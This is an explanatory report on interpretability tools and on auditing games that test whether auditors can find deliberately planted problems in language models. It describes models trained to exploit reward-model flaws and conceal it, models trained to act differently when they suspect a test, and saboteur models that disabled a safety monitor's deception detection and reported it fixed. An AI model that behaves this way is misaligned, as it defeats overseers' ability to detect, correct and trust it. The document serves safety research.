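By September, Amodei was asking for more time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argued that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI. He thought that spending an extra year or two on alignment before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026), a newsletter article on the essay, reports that Amodei named interpretability as one of four areas that would benefit from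 the extra time. He again compared it to a brain scan, this time an fMRI.

This suggests that he did not think interpretability was keeping up. It doesn't prove that he had given up on 2027, since a tool that already detected most problems could still benefit from another year of work. Of his three forecasts from April 2025, the one about very powerful AI seems closest to coming true. In November he wrote that AI was surpassing human capabilities in one domain after another.

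His view of what governments should require has also changed. In 2025 he thought it made no sense to require companies to scan their models, because the practice was too undeveloped to know what a law should require. He wanted governments to require only that companies disclose how they tested models, including with interpretability. In November 2026 he proposed five principles for legislation, which include testing and auditing but don't mention interpretability by name.

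The 6 to 18 months in Lindsey's December update are a planning horizon, not a deadline. They extend past the date implied by either reading of "by 2027".

Since the original essay, neither Amodei nor Anthropic appears to have publicly repeated, changed or withdrawn the 2027 date, or declared the goal met. This may not mean much, since the date appeared in one sentence of a long essay and a team can work towards a goal without mentioning it. But Anthropic has since published several statements about what it wants from interpretability, with other dates or none.

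### What a checkable goal would look like

Anthropic did not publish criteria for deciding whether it had met the goal. Amodei did not specify a detection rate, a false-alarm rate, a list of problems or a set of models to test the tools on, or say who would judge the result. The field was young, and a precise target set in April 2025 might have measured the wrong thing.

Anthropic has written precise goals for other work. In February 2026 it committed to building, by January 1, 2027, an internal method for finding jailbreaks in its chemical and biological weapons filters that was at least as good as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find weaknesses. It then compared its automated system with the best human entry on 8 questions for each of 3 generations of filter. The system did better in 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied in the other, and Anthropic declared the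 goal complete on October 6. Anthropic assessed its own result, but readers can see what it measured and disagree with its conclusion.

An equivalent for interpretability might go like this. By December 31, 2027, auditors using white-box tools will examine 100 models they have not seen before, 50 with a severe planted problem and 50 without. They will find at least 80% of the problems and raise false alarms on at most 5% of the sound models. Before the test, Anthropic will publish the kinds of problem it covers and how it defines "severe". A second group of auditors will examine the same models using only behavioural methods, to show what the white-box tools added. People outside the company will plant the problems and mark the answers.

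These figures are illustrative, and even a test of this size would leave a lot of uncertainty. If the auditors found 40 of the 50 problems, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 67% to 89%. If they raised no false alarms on the 50 sound models, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 6%. Planted problems may also be easier or harder to find than those that arise by accident in training, so a good score would not necessarily carry over to a new Claude model.

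Outside evaluators could check whether Anthropic has met the 2027 goal. In September, Amodei committed the company to giving them ongoing, employee-like access, and part of their role is to verify that it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic could report the result in its planned annual series on how it measures up to its charter. The first in the series, the *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), opens its assessment with the heading "The technical problems of AI safety are solved". But evaluators would currently have to decide what the 2027 goal means before they could verify it.

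## How the team's tools detect a problem inside a model

Any test of the 2027 goal would require auditors to judge from lists of thousands of numbers whether a model has a problem. The interpretability team has several tools for this. Some detect only what the auditor chooses to look for, others can reveal something unexpected, and all of them produce errors.

The simplest tool, the linear probe, is older than Anthropic. A probe is a direction in activation space that researchers find from labelled examples. For a deception probe, they might collect activations from 1,000 honest answers and 1,000 deceptive ones, then compute the direction that best separates the two groups. A high score on that direction counts as a warning. Scoring takes so little computation that a developer can run a probe on every word a model processes.

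A probe's reliability is limited by the examples used to train it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) warns that probes detect correlations, so a probe may pick up something that plays no part in the model's behaviour. If the deceptive answers in the examples happened to be longer than the honest ones, the probe might mostly measure length. Researchers also can't build a probe for a problem they haven't thought of.

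### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder finds directions in a model's activations without labelled examples. To do this, it has to undo superposition, the overlap that lets the model represent more concepts than its activations have dimensions.

A model with two positions has room for only two directions at right angles, which don't interfere with each other. It could fit a third by spacing all three 120 degrees apart. An activation of strength 1 along one direction would then score 1 on that direction and −0.5 on each of the others, so it would still be clear which concept was present. If two concepts were present at once, each would score only 0.5. A model can still work with this interference because any one text involves only a few of the concepts it has learned.

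The autoencoder has two parts. The encoder turns an activation, x, into a much longer list, f, which gives the strength of every feature:

f = ReLU(W₁x + b₁)

Here W₁ is a table of weights that scores the activation against each feature, b₁ sets a threshold for each one, and ReLU turns negative results into zero. Most features end up at exactly zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation from the features that remain:

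x̂ = W₂f + b₂

Each column of W₂ is one feature's direction. The decoder multiplies each direction by that feature's strength, adds them all up, and adds a constant, b₂. During training, a computer adjusts the weights to make the following loss as small as possible:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The first term is the rebuilding error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the total strength of the active features, and λ sets how much it counts. (This assumes that every direction has length 1. Otherwise the autoencoder could escape the penalty by using tiny strengths and very long directions.)

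Suppose the autoencoder has the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), the last of which is the "this is a test" feature from the earlier example. It could rebuild the activation (3, 4) perfectly by using the first direction at strength 3 and the second at strength 4, for a total of 7, or by using the third direction alone at strength 5. The penalty is smaller for the lower total, so training favours the single feature. Over billions of activations, this produces a set of features of which only a few are active at a time, and many of them match concepts that people recognise.

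The penalty also distorts the readings. With λ = 0.1, the loss is lowest when the third feature has a strength of 4.95 instead of 5. This difference hardly matters, but a concept with a strength below 0.05 would disappear. Researchers can lower λ to keep faint concepts, but more features will then be active, and they will be harder to interpret.

The features come without labels, so a person or another AI model has to read the texts that activate each one most strongly and guess what they have in common. An auditor can then look for features that are active when they shouldn't be, such as one for fabricated data while a model reports its test results. But a feature labelled "deception" may actually respond to crime fiction, and the auditor would get false alarms whenever a user asked for help with a detective novel.

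Missing features are a bigger problem for detection. In 2024, the team found about 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, far short of Amodei's guess of a billion or more concepts. Autoencoders still tend to miss concepts that rarely appear in their training text. Such concepts add almost nothing to the loss, so training does little to make the autoencoder learn them.

An auditor may be looking for that sort of concept. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a test model that had learned to exploit known flaws in the system that graded it, for instance by adding chocolate to recipes. An autoencoder trained on general text had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the idea of exploiting the grader.

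### Google DeepMind's negative results

In early 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested whether sparse autoencoders could help detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including kinds of prompt that were missing from the training examples. Developers face the same difficulty because people keep inventing new jailbreaks. The detectors built on autoencoder features did worse than linear probes, which also need little compute. After this and similar work, the team deprioritized basic research on sparse autoencoders. Other researchers compared the two methods across many datasets that year and also found that simple probes did better on average.

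One likely reason is that an autoencoder never rebuilds an activation perfectly, so a detector that uses only the features misses some of the information, while a probe works on the whole activation. But the test also suited probes, because the researchers knew what they were looking for and had labelled examples. An auditor who doesn't know what is wrong with a model can't train a probe to find it, but a list of active features might suggest where to start.

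In December 2025, the team turned away from ambitious reverse engineering to what it calls pragmatic interpretability. Smith and colleagues want researchers to judge their progress by proxy tasks, which are measurable stand-ins for the safety problems they hope to solve. A sparse autoencoder would fail by this standard if it gave a fascinating picture of a model but did worse than a probe on the task.

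In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, cited Anthropic's work to support his team's shift to pragmatic interpretability. He pointed out that simple steering had worked better than more complex methods when Anthropic studied evaluation awareness in a Claude Sonnet model.

One reader objected, in a comment on the announcement by Smith and colleagues, that it is nearly impossible to predict how the most important discoveries will be useful. Newton and Darwin could not have predicted the uses of theirs. This is a good argument for letting some people study neural networks out of curiosity, but it is weaker when applied to a team that expects to need working tools within a year or two.

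Anthropic does not appear to have published a direct reply, but its team has since made a similar change. Sparse autoencoders added little in some of Anthropic's 2026 audit tests.

### Circuit tracing

Circuit tracing tries to work out how one active feature leads to another on a single prompt, which a list of active features doesn't show. In their 2025 paper on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues prompted the model with "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" and traced how it arrived at "Austin".

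They first built a stand-in for part of the model. They trained a relative of the sparse autoencoder, called a transcoder, to predict what that part of each layer would compute, using features that people could label. This let them calculate how much each active feature added to each later one. Where the stand-in and the real model disagreed, they put the difference back in as an error term that nobody can interpret. They then removed the weaker connections and grouped features with similar meanings, which left a diagram with these main steps:

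1. The word "Dallas" activates features for Dallas, while "capital" and "state" activate features for those ideas.
2. The Dallas and "state" features together activate features for Texas, a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer.
3. The "capital" features activate a group that makes the model more likely to name a capital city.
4. This group and the Texas features together activate features for saying "Austin", and the model says it.

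The diagram also had a weaker direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so the model was partly relying on a simple association between the two cities. To check the main route, the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features, and the model answered "Sacramento".

Traces are useful to auditors because they can reveal when a model reached an answer differently from the way described in its own explanation. In its audit of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic used a trace to check why the model had ignored a result from a calculation tool.

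Most attempts at tracing are less successful than the Dallas example. Lindsey and colleagues reported that their method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even those traces captured only part of what the model was doing. When the team ran a stand-in for a smaller research model without the error terms, it predicted the same next word as the original only about half the time. The method also takes as given which earlier words the model draws on at each step. It can show that information travelled from "Dallas" to the end of the sentence, but not why the model drew on that word. A person needed a few hours to make sense of a trace for a prompt of a few dozen words.

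A method with these limits cannot detect most problems by itself. It is more useful after another tool has flagged a possible problem, when an auditor has one suspicious passage and a specific question about it.

Training the transcoder adds to the computation required, but recent work suggests that researchers may not always need one. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) went back to single neurons, the units inside a layer's multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each word separately. They found that these neurons describe a model's computation about as sparsely as the features of a sparse autoencoder do. They then traced circuits directly through the neurons without training a second network.

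This finding is compatible with years of research showing that single neurons respond to several unrelated concepts, because such a neuron can still be one of only a few that matter for a particular prompt. But even a short list of neurons can be hard to interpret, since someone still has to work out what each one is doing in that context.

Interest in neurons has revived. In November, Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring the insides of models, announced on its blog, *The Residual Stream* (2026), that it had added 8.6 million neurons from nine models and 1.3 million user-contributed explanations.

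### Steering

Replacing Texas with California is an example of steering, which means changing a model's activations while it runs. In the basic form, researchers replace an activation h with h + αv, where v is the direction for a concept and α, which can be negative, sets the strength.

Researchers can also remove a concept completely. For example, if the activation is (5, 0) and the "this is a test" direction is (0.6, 0.8), the score is 5 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 3. Researchers subtract 3 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.8, 2.4), which leaves (3.2, −2.4). The new score is 3.2 × 0.6 − 2.4 × 0.8 = 0. The part of the activation at right angles to that direction is unchanged.

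An auditor can test whether a representation affects a model's behaviour by removing it and checking whether the behaviour changes. Suppose a model behaves well in all 100 runs of a safety test, but behaves badly in 20 of 100 when the auditor removes the direction that represents "this is a test". The model may have behaved well partly because it recognised the test. But damaging a model's activations in any way can make it act strangely, so the auditor should also remove a random direction of the same size for comparison. If that produces bad behaviour in only one run out of 100, the auditor can be much more confident that recognising the test contributed to the good behaviour.

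The direction can also be found by subtraction, without a sparse autoencoder. For Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used directions that the audit team had found this way. The team recorded the model's activations on a prompt stating that the model was being tested, recorded them again on a matched prompt without that statement, and took the difference. Adding this difference to the model's activations, at about a tenth of the size of a typical activation, generally left the model's writing coherent.

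Auditors have to find the right steering strength by trial and error, since weak steering may do nothing and strong steering can turn the output into nonsense. Some features have little effect at any reasonable strength, even though they respond reliably to a concept. Anthropic reported in May 2026 that a feature's connections to later parts of the model help predict whether changing it will change the model's behaviour. When steering has no effect, the concept may be unimportant, or the auditor may have steered in the wrong direction or at the wrong layer.

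### Natural language autoencoders

In May 2026, Anthropic published a method called a natural language autoencoder, which describes an activation in a few short paragraphs of English, so the auditor does not have to interpret features. It works like a sparse autoencoder but produces text instead of a list of feature strengths.

It consists of two language models, which both start as copies of the model under study. The first, the activation verbalizer, receives a fixed prompt to describe an activation, which is inserted where one of the words would normally go, and writes an explanation. The second, the activation reconstructor, produces an estimate of the original activation from that explanation alone. If h is the original and ĥ is the reconstruction, the loss is the average of ‖h − ĥ‖², the same reconstruction error as before.

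Training compares the reconstructor's output with the original activation after each attempt and adjusts its weights slightly to bring the two closer. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement. It writes several explanations of the same activation, and training makes it more likely to write the ones that led to good reconstructions.

Two untrained copies make no progress together, because the verbalizer has never met an activation in place of a word and writes nonsense. The team therefore began by training both on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. This starting point explained about 30% to 40% of the variation in activations, and further training raised the figure to between 60% and 80%. (A score of 0% would mean doing no better than guessing the average activation every time.)

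The loss rewards any text that gets the reconstructor close to the right numbers, even if the text is false. In one example, the model was processing a passage about Korean historical records, and the explanation named a chronicle, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, that the passage never mentioned. The name still gives the reconstructor information about the topic, Korean court history, so the verbalizer can get a good score while being wrong about the passage.

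The verbalizer is also a capable language model, so it can guess details that an activation doesn't encode. If an activation encodes only that a text is about a royal dynasty, the verbalizer may add a specific king. The first round of training could encourage this, because the verbalizer learned to write confident accounts of a model's thoughts from examples that were guesses. For these examples, the team had asked Opus 4.5 to describe what a language model reading each passage would be "thinking about", and Opus saw only the passages, not the activations.

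In principle, the two models could develop a private code, in which odd phrasing carries information that a human reader would miss. The team looked for one by paraphrasing explanations, shuffling their points and translating them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words. But in some early runs without the summaries, the explanations turned into garbled text while reconstruction kept improving, so a private code could still develop if training goes on long enough.

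Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured the false claims by comparing explanations with the passages the model had been reading. The rate of false claims was substantial and stayed roughly flat through training. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations, and claims that recurred at several nearby words were more likely to be true. The team therefore looks for repeated themes in the explanations and distrusts the details.

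These checks work only for claims about the text. An auditor cares more about claims such as "the model suspects a test", which cannot be compared with any passage. Even an obvious mismatch with the text is hard to judge. If an explanation mentions dogs while the model is reading a baking recipe, the verbalizer has probably made a mistake, but the model may have made one too. *How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders*, an outside test of the method, does not call implausible explanations false, because they may describe the underlying computation.

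Researchers can partly check an explanation by steering the model. When Opus 4.6 was about to write the second line of a couplet, the explanation suggested that it was planning to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse throughout the explanation, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and steered the model along the difference between the two results. The model began ending the line with "mouse" or "house", but the edit worked only about half the time and some of the lines were strange.

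A second experiment is better evidence, because the edit did not contain the new answer. A user asked the model for a random odd number, but a line of code in its instructions showed a reward for even numbers. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanations and steered the model with the difference between the two versions, it gave odd numbers much more often. Steering in a random direction had less effect. But the model's behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the team could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

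The method's main advantage is that an auditor doesn't have to ask it a question. The auditor can read its output and notice that the model has a suspicion about graders or a wrong belief about the user. This makes the method suited to finding problems that the model represents but doesn't mention.

The computation required limits how much of a transcript an auditor can read this way. Each explanation takes about 500 tokens (the words and word pieces that a language model processes), so explaining every token of a 10,000-token transcript would mean generating 5 million tokens. The team considers full coverage impractical for transcripts longer than roughly 10,000 tokens. Training also takes a lot of computation. The main stage took a day and a half on 16 processors for Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model that is much smaller than the best commercial ones.

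Auditors examine only a sample of a model's tokens, so they miss some evidence. When the team measured evaluation awareness from 50 tokens per response, it found less in one scenario than the model had openly stated, because the relevant sentences took up a small part of a very long response. The choice of layer also matters. On the test model that exploited its grader, an autoencoder trained on a layer just before the middle of the model produced explanations that mentioned the grader's flaws, but one trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through did not. A model may also contain information that it cannot put into words, such as the trigger for a hidden behaviour.

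### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens gets words out of an activation with much less compute. Anthropic introduced it in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It estimates which words a model would become more likely to say, now or later, if the activation changed very slightly.

Suppose raising the first number in an activation by 0.01 raises the model's later score for the word "spider" by 0.03 in one text, 0.01 in another and 0.02 in a third. Per unit of change, the effects are 3, 1 and 2, which average 2. If a new activation has a 4 in that position, the position adds 4 × 2 = 8 to the score for "spider". For each word in the model's vocabulary, the lens calculates the contribution from every position and adds them up. It then lists the words with the highest scores.

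In practice, researchers average the effect of each layer's activation, h, on the activation in the final layer, and then use the model's own last step to turn the result into words:

J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

word scores = W × norm(Jh)

A table of effects like J is called a Jacobian, which gives the lens its name. W is the table the model normally uses to score possible next words, and "norm" is a standard rescaling. In a single text, a small change might make "spider" more likely for reasons peculiar to that text. Averaging over 1,000 texts cancels out most of these peculiarities and leaves the general tendency. The result is a single linear map for each layer, which an auditor can apply to any activation from that layer with one multiplication.

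Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes a model completing "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens lists "spider" partway through the layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the "spider" direction with the "ant" direction, the model answered 6 instead of 8. Replacing "France" with "China" in the same way changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language, continent and currency.

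The lens picks out a small but influential part of what a model represents. The researchers split the representations of many concepts into a part the lens could read, which held only 6% to 7% of the variation, and the rest. They then asked the model to think of something, such as a sport, and swapped in a different one. The new item appeared among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials when they swapped the readable part, compared with 5% when they swapped the rest.

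The processing that the lens doesn't read still matters for detection. When the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" inside the model as it read a Spanish passage, the model named the language as French but still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. Well-practised skills seem to bypass the part that the lens reads. The paper warns that misbehaviour could also bypass it if training has made that misbehaviour automatic. A reading that shows no problem would then be least informative about a model's most ingrained misbehaviour.

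The lens can also name only concepts that are a single token in the model's vocabulary. It shows "prompt injection", an attack hidden in material that a model reads, as two separate words, and an idea without a short name may not show up at all. The lens lists words without showing how they relate, so "user", "deceive" and "boss" could mean that the user is deceiving a boss or that the model is planning to deceive both. Readings from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise, and some later readings make no sense.

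Nanda, who wrote *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* at Anthropic's request, considers the lens about as useful as sparse autoencoders and easier to use. Nanda's group reproduced many of the results on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open Chinese model, using only 25 texts. A rough version for a model with 397 billion weights took about an hour on eight processors. Nanda expects the lens to miss some concepts and report others that aren't there, and would use it more to suggest explanations for a model's behaviour than to confirm them. One commenter on the review had tried using the lens to detect hidden behaviour. It produced no pattern of false alarms on ordinary examples but did not beat a simple word-counting method by the margin the commenter had set in advance.

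Nanda also sees a weakness in steering with the lens. To check whether a model behaves well because it suspects it is being tested, Anthropic removed the directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional". This might only stop the model from writing those words, and not having written "this is fake" could by itself change how the model behaves afterwards. Nanda still expects part of the effect to be real, because the model had also behaved well in runs where it never expressed suspicion.

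The lens may not work on every model. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compared it with an older method, the logit lens, on GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019. The logit lens skips the averaging and applies the model's last step directly to earlier layers. It did better at every layer on one of the post's measures, and using 150 texts instead of 30 made almost no difference. Anthropic had studied mainly large commercial models and does not know how the effect depends on size, so the failure is more informative about which models the lens works on than about its readings of Claude.

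In October 2026 the team published the J++ lens, an extension that deals with noise in the average. In the "spider" example, if a numerical quirk made a fourth text give an effect of 50, the average would jump from 2 to 14. The J++ lens groups similar activations, calculates a separate table for each group, and learns how much weight to give each table, mostly discarding the groups that produce bad readings. It then combines the rest into one table per layer, so using it takes no more computation than using the original. Anthropic found that it more reliably showed the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning. It is still limited to single tokens and to whatever the model can put into words.

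### How the tools compare

Each tool has different weaknesses, so auditors learn the most by using several on the same passage. They might run the Jacobian lens over a whole transcript, use a natural language autoencoder on the passages that look odd, and then test their explanation with steering or a circuit trace. Agreement between tools is weaker evidence when they share a limitation. For example, the lens and the natural language autoencoder both detect only what a model can put into words.

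| Tool | Needs | Cost | Can reveal | Can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Labelled examples of the problem | Very low | A known problem, at every word | Problems nobody has thought of; may measure a mere correlate |
| Sparse autoencoder | A huge number of activations, and labels for the features | High to train, low to run | Unexpected concepts | Rare or faint concepts |
| Circuit tracing | A trained transcoder (or single neurons) and one specific prompt | Hours of human work per prompt | The steps that led to an answer | Most of the computation; worked on about a quarter of prompts |
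| Steering | A direction to change and a behaviour to measure | Low, but needs repeated runs | Whether a concept affects behaviour | Causes that lie in another direction or layer |
| Natural language autoencoder | Two further language models, trained together | High to train and to run | Unspoken beliefs and suspicions, in sentences | Anything outside the sampled words; adds false details |
| Jacobian lens | The model's weights and between a few dozen and 1,000 texts | Low | Unspoken concepts, as single words | Automatic habits, ideas without a one-word name, and how concepts relate |

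## Tests on models with deliberately planted problems

Nobody knows how many problems a new Claude model has, so it's impossible to measure what share of them an audit finds. Researchers therefore train a model to have a known flaw and test whether auditors who haven't been told what it is can find it. Researchers call the flawed model a model organism, after the mice and fruit flies that biologists study in place of people, and the exercise an auditing game.

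By giving the same model to auditors with and without white-box tools, researchers can also measure what the tools add.

### The hidden-objective experiment

In March 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic published the best-known auditing game, an experiment with a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. Developers often train a language model using a reward model, a second model that scores its answers in place of a human judge. Reward models make mistakes, such as giving extra credit for something irrelevant. The researchers wanted a model whose secret aim was to exploit those mistakes, whether or not this served the user.

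Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe how the researchers planted the aim in two stages. The researchers first trained the model on text that included invented documents about a supposed University of Oxford study. The study listed 52 preferences that all reward models were said to share. Some were harmless, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes, and others were dangerous, such as a dislike of advice to see a doctor. The researchers then trained the model to act on 47 of the 52 preferences and to conceal that it was doing so.

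Anyone who asks this model for an omelette recipe may notice that it includes chocolate. The auditors had a much harder task. To win, they had to find the shared cause of the chocolate, the missing medical advice and dozens of other oddities.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that four teams of researchers investigated the model without knowing its aim, and that three of them found it. Sparse autoencoders were one of several techniques in the game. According to *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026), teams identified the aim by inspecting which features were active.

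This shows that interpretability can help, but not that the teams needed it. Four teams are too few to separate the value of a tool from the skill of the people using it, and the same people can't repeat the test because they now know the answer. Anthropic later explained that the interpretability tools worked by helping auditors trace the odd behaviour back to the training data. An auditor who can search that data directly may not need the tools.

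### Replaying the game with AI auditors

AI auditors can repeat the same auditing game hundreds of times without remembering the answer. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* introduced an agent that questions a model, searches its training data and uses interpretability tools. The agent found the model's hidden aim in 13% of attempts under realistic conditions. Its main weakness was settling on an early hypothesis and no longer looking for others. When Anthropic ran many copies in parallel and had another agent combine their findings, the success rate rose to 42%.

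Anthropic concluded that interpretability tools and training-data search were both key to winning. But the sparse autoencoder helped only when its own training text included the fake Oxford documents, and agents using one trained without them failed. The tool may therefore have been an indirect way to search for incriminating documents, which may not exist for a flaw that arises by accident.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran a harder version for their 2026 paper on natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in English. They trained their interpretability tools only on generic text, and in some runs they also stopped the auditor from searching the flawed model's training data. They chose Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor because it had no information about the published game.

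Auditors that had the new tool but not the training data found the hidden aim in 12% to 15% of attempts. Auditors with neither succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical successful attempt, the auditor asked for a recipe, noticed chocolate in the answer, ran the tool over the answer and read explanations that described the chocolate as a known bias of reward models. The sparse autoencoder, which had no feature for exploiting the grader, did not reliably improve the success rate in any version of the test.

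The improvement is large, but several details affect how to read it:

- The tool started as a copy of the flawed model, so its weights already contained what that model had learned about the fake study. This is a fair test, because Anthropic would build the tool from the model under audit in practice too.
- The researchers extended the earlier scoring rules to give credit for evidence from a model's internals. They had found that the old rules undervalued it, but the change means that the 2026 scores can't be compared directly with the 13% from 2025.
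- The tool helped auditors explain the odd behaviours but did not help them find significantly more of them.
- When auditors could search only the text that contained the Oxford documents, they often looked up "reward model" and found the answer almost at once. In that version the new tool made no improvement and was almost a distraction.

Interpretability was unnecessary when the auditor could search the right documents. Without access to them, interpretability accounted for most of the improvement in the success rate, but at least 85% of the audits still failed.

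### AuditBench

All these results come from one flawed model. Sheshadri and colleagues at the Anthropic Fellows Program, Anthropic and other institutions built AuditBench, a set of 56 flawed models. Each is a version of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours. These include flattering every user, quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and faking solutions to impossible programming problems.

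The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways, training some models on conversations that demonstrated it and others on 40,000 invented documents that described it. They then trained the models not to confess, using either a milder method that had the model imitate evasive answers or a harsher one that also penalised confessions. Combining these methods produced four versions of each behaviour.

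Many of the models simply admitted the behaviour, so the researchers had to stop them from confessing. Sheshadri and colleagues found that models trained on documents confessed in about 51% of tests before this step and about 2% after the harsher method.

The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. After each investigation it made up to ten guesses, and it won if any of them was right. With ordinary conversation alone, it succeeded 35.5% of the time. The three best tools were all behavioural, and each used a second AI model to write a wide variety of prompts:

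- Having the flawed model continue pieces of raw text, outside any conversation, raised the success rate to 58.0%.
- Having it write the user's next message instead of its own raised the rate to 53.2%.
- Writing the first words of its answer for it raised the rate to 51.6%.

White-box tools gave mixed results that depended on how the researchers had trained the flawed model. The table compares the average of five white-box tools with conversation alone.

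| How researchers planted the behaviour | How they trained against confessing | Change in success rate with a white-box tool |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Milder | Up 6.7 percentage points |
| Demonstrations | Milder | Almost none |
| Documents | Harsher | Down 3.5 points |
| Demonstrations | Harsher | Down 3.8 points |

Across all four groups, the average effect is close to zero. Much of this is due to one tool, which steered models towards honesty. It made them admit to faults they did not have, so the auditor wasted time on false leads. The tool's success rate was 22.3%. The other four white-box tools must have averaged roughly 3 points above plain conversation.

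An extra tool can lower an auditing agent's score because the agent has limited time. Some tools also produced good evidence, but the agent failed to use it. For the model that faked programming solutions, a sparse autoencoder picked out features for the format of competition problems. The agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code, and never tested whether the solutions were real.

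In other cases, white-box tools made a large difference. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. In one version of this model, the auditor found the behaviour in 1 of 16 attempts by conversation alone, 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, and 14 of 16 with an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about activations. But two of the behavioural tools did slightly better, at 15 of 16.

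Another model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treated everyone else normally. No white-box tool helped with this model. Several of them read activations from 50 generic prompts, which probably didn't lead the model to represent its user as an Anthropic researcher. When the auditor had the model write the user's messages, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, and this exposed the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts.

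These results are a lower bound on what white-box tools can do, because AuditBench came out before natural language autoencoders and the Jacobian lens, and a more capable auditor might make better use of noisy evidence. But the results also show why white-box tools need to be compared with strong behavioural methods. If Sheshadri and colleagues had compared the activation oracle only with plain conversation, its result of 14 out of 16 would have looked like one that only interpretability could achieve.

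*Pando* (2026), another benchmark, is designed around the problem that a white-box tool can appear to help merely because it leads the auditor to ask better questions. It therefore gives every method the same ten questions and answers and has it predict the model's other decisions. Some of the models explain their decisions truthfully, some don't explain them and some give misleading explanations. When the explanations were truthful, behavioural methods matched or beat every white-box method. But truthful explanations are the easy case, and auditors want interpretability mainly for models whose explanations they can't trust.

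### A blind test of Anthropic's own audit

The games so far tested tools, but a company deciding whether to release a model relies on its whole audit. Anthropic, which has promised to test its audits with planted problems, published a first attempt in January 2026. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage Anthropic's work. One version, when asked to repair a safety monitor that kept crashing, switched off the monitor's deception detection and reported that the monitor was fixed.

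A researcher who does similar work in Anthropic's real audits received these three models and two harmless ones. An automated agent had already produced about 2,100 test transcripts for each audit, using the company's normal settings. The researcher identified all five models correctly within two hours. Tossing a coin for each model would get all five right about 3% of the time. The researcher put the chance that each saboteur was trying to sabotage the company at above 97% and wrote that they would try hard to block a broad release.

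The automated agent alone would have caught only one of the three. It had flagged incriminating transcripts from the other two, but these did not stand out in the averages or the overall summary because even the harmless models misbehaved fairly often. The researcher caught the other two by reading the highest-scoring transcripts.

This was an easy test of behavioural auditing, because Treutlein and colleagues had not trained the sabotaging models to hide what they were doing. The result is good evidence that Anthropic would notice a model that sabotaged its work openly, but it doesn't show what interpretability would add if the sabotage were better hidden.

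### How many test models are enough

An audit would have to pass 29 independent tests in a row before Anthropic could say with 95% confidence that it finds more than 90% of planted problems. If the true rate were exactly 90%, the chance of passing *n* tests without a miss would be 0.9ⁿ, which is 5.2% for 28 tests and 4.7% for 29.

A single miss makes the requirement much larger, as does a higher pass mark:

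| Detection rate to be shown, with 95% confidence | Tests needed with no misses | Tests needed with one miss |
|---|---|---|
| More than 50% | 5 | 8 |
| More than 80% | 14 | 22 |
| More than 90% | 29 | 46 |
| More than 99% | 299 | 473 |

If "most" means more than half, detecting five different problems out of five would be enough to show it. No white-box result described here comes near that standard. The auditors with natural language autoencoders failed far more often than they succeeded, and the white-box tools in AuditBench averaged 46.9% even on the easiest group of models. False alarms need a separate test. To show that an audit wrongly flags fewer than 5% of sound models, Anthropic would need to audit 59 sound models without a false alarm. AuditBench has no sound models, and it doesn't penalize an auditor for nine wrong guesses if the tenth is right.

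AuditBench's 56 models may not be 56 independent tests, because they share one base model and only 14 behaviours. If the four versions of a behaviour tended to be found or missed together, there would effectively be only 14 tests, and a perfect score would show a detection rate above 81%, compared with 95% for 56 independent tests. The 16 attempts on each model don't solve this, because they measure how much the auditor's results vary by chance and don't test it on more kinds of problem.

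The other games are much smaller by this measure. Catching all three saboteurs shows only that the audit detects more than 37% of models like them. The hidden-objective game has a single flawed model, so even an auditor that won every time might be good at finding only that particular secret.

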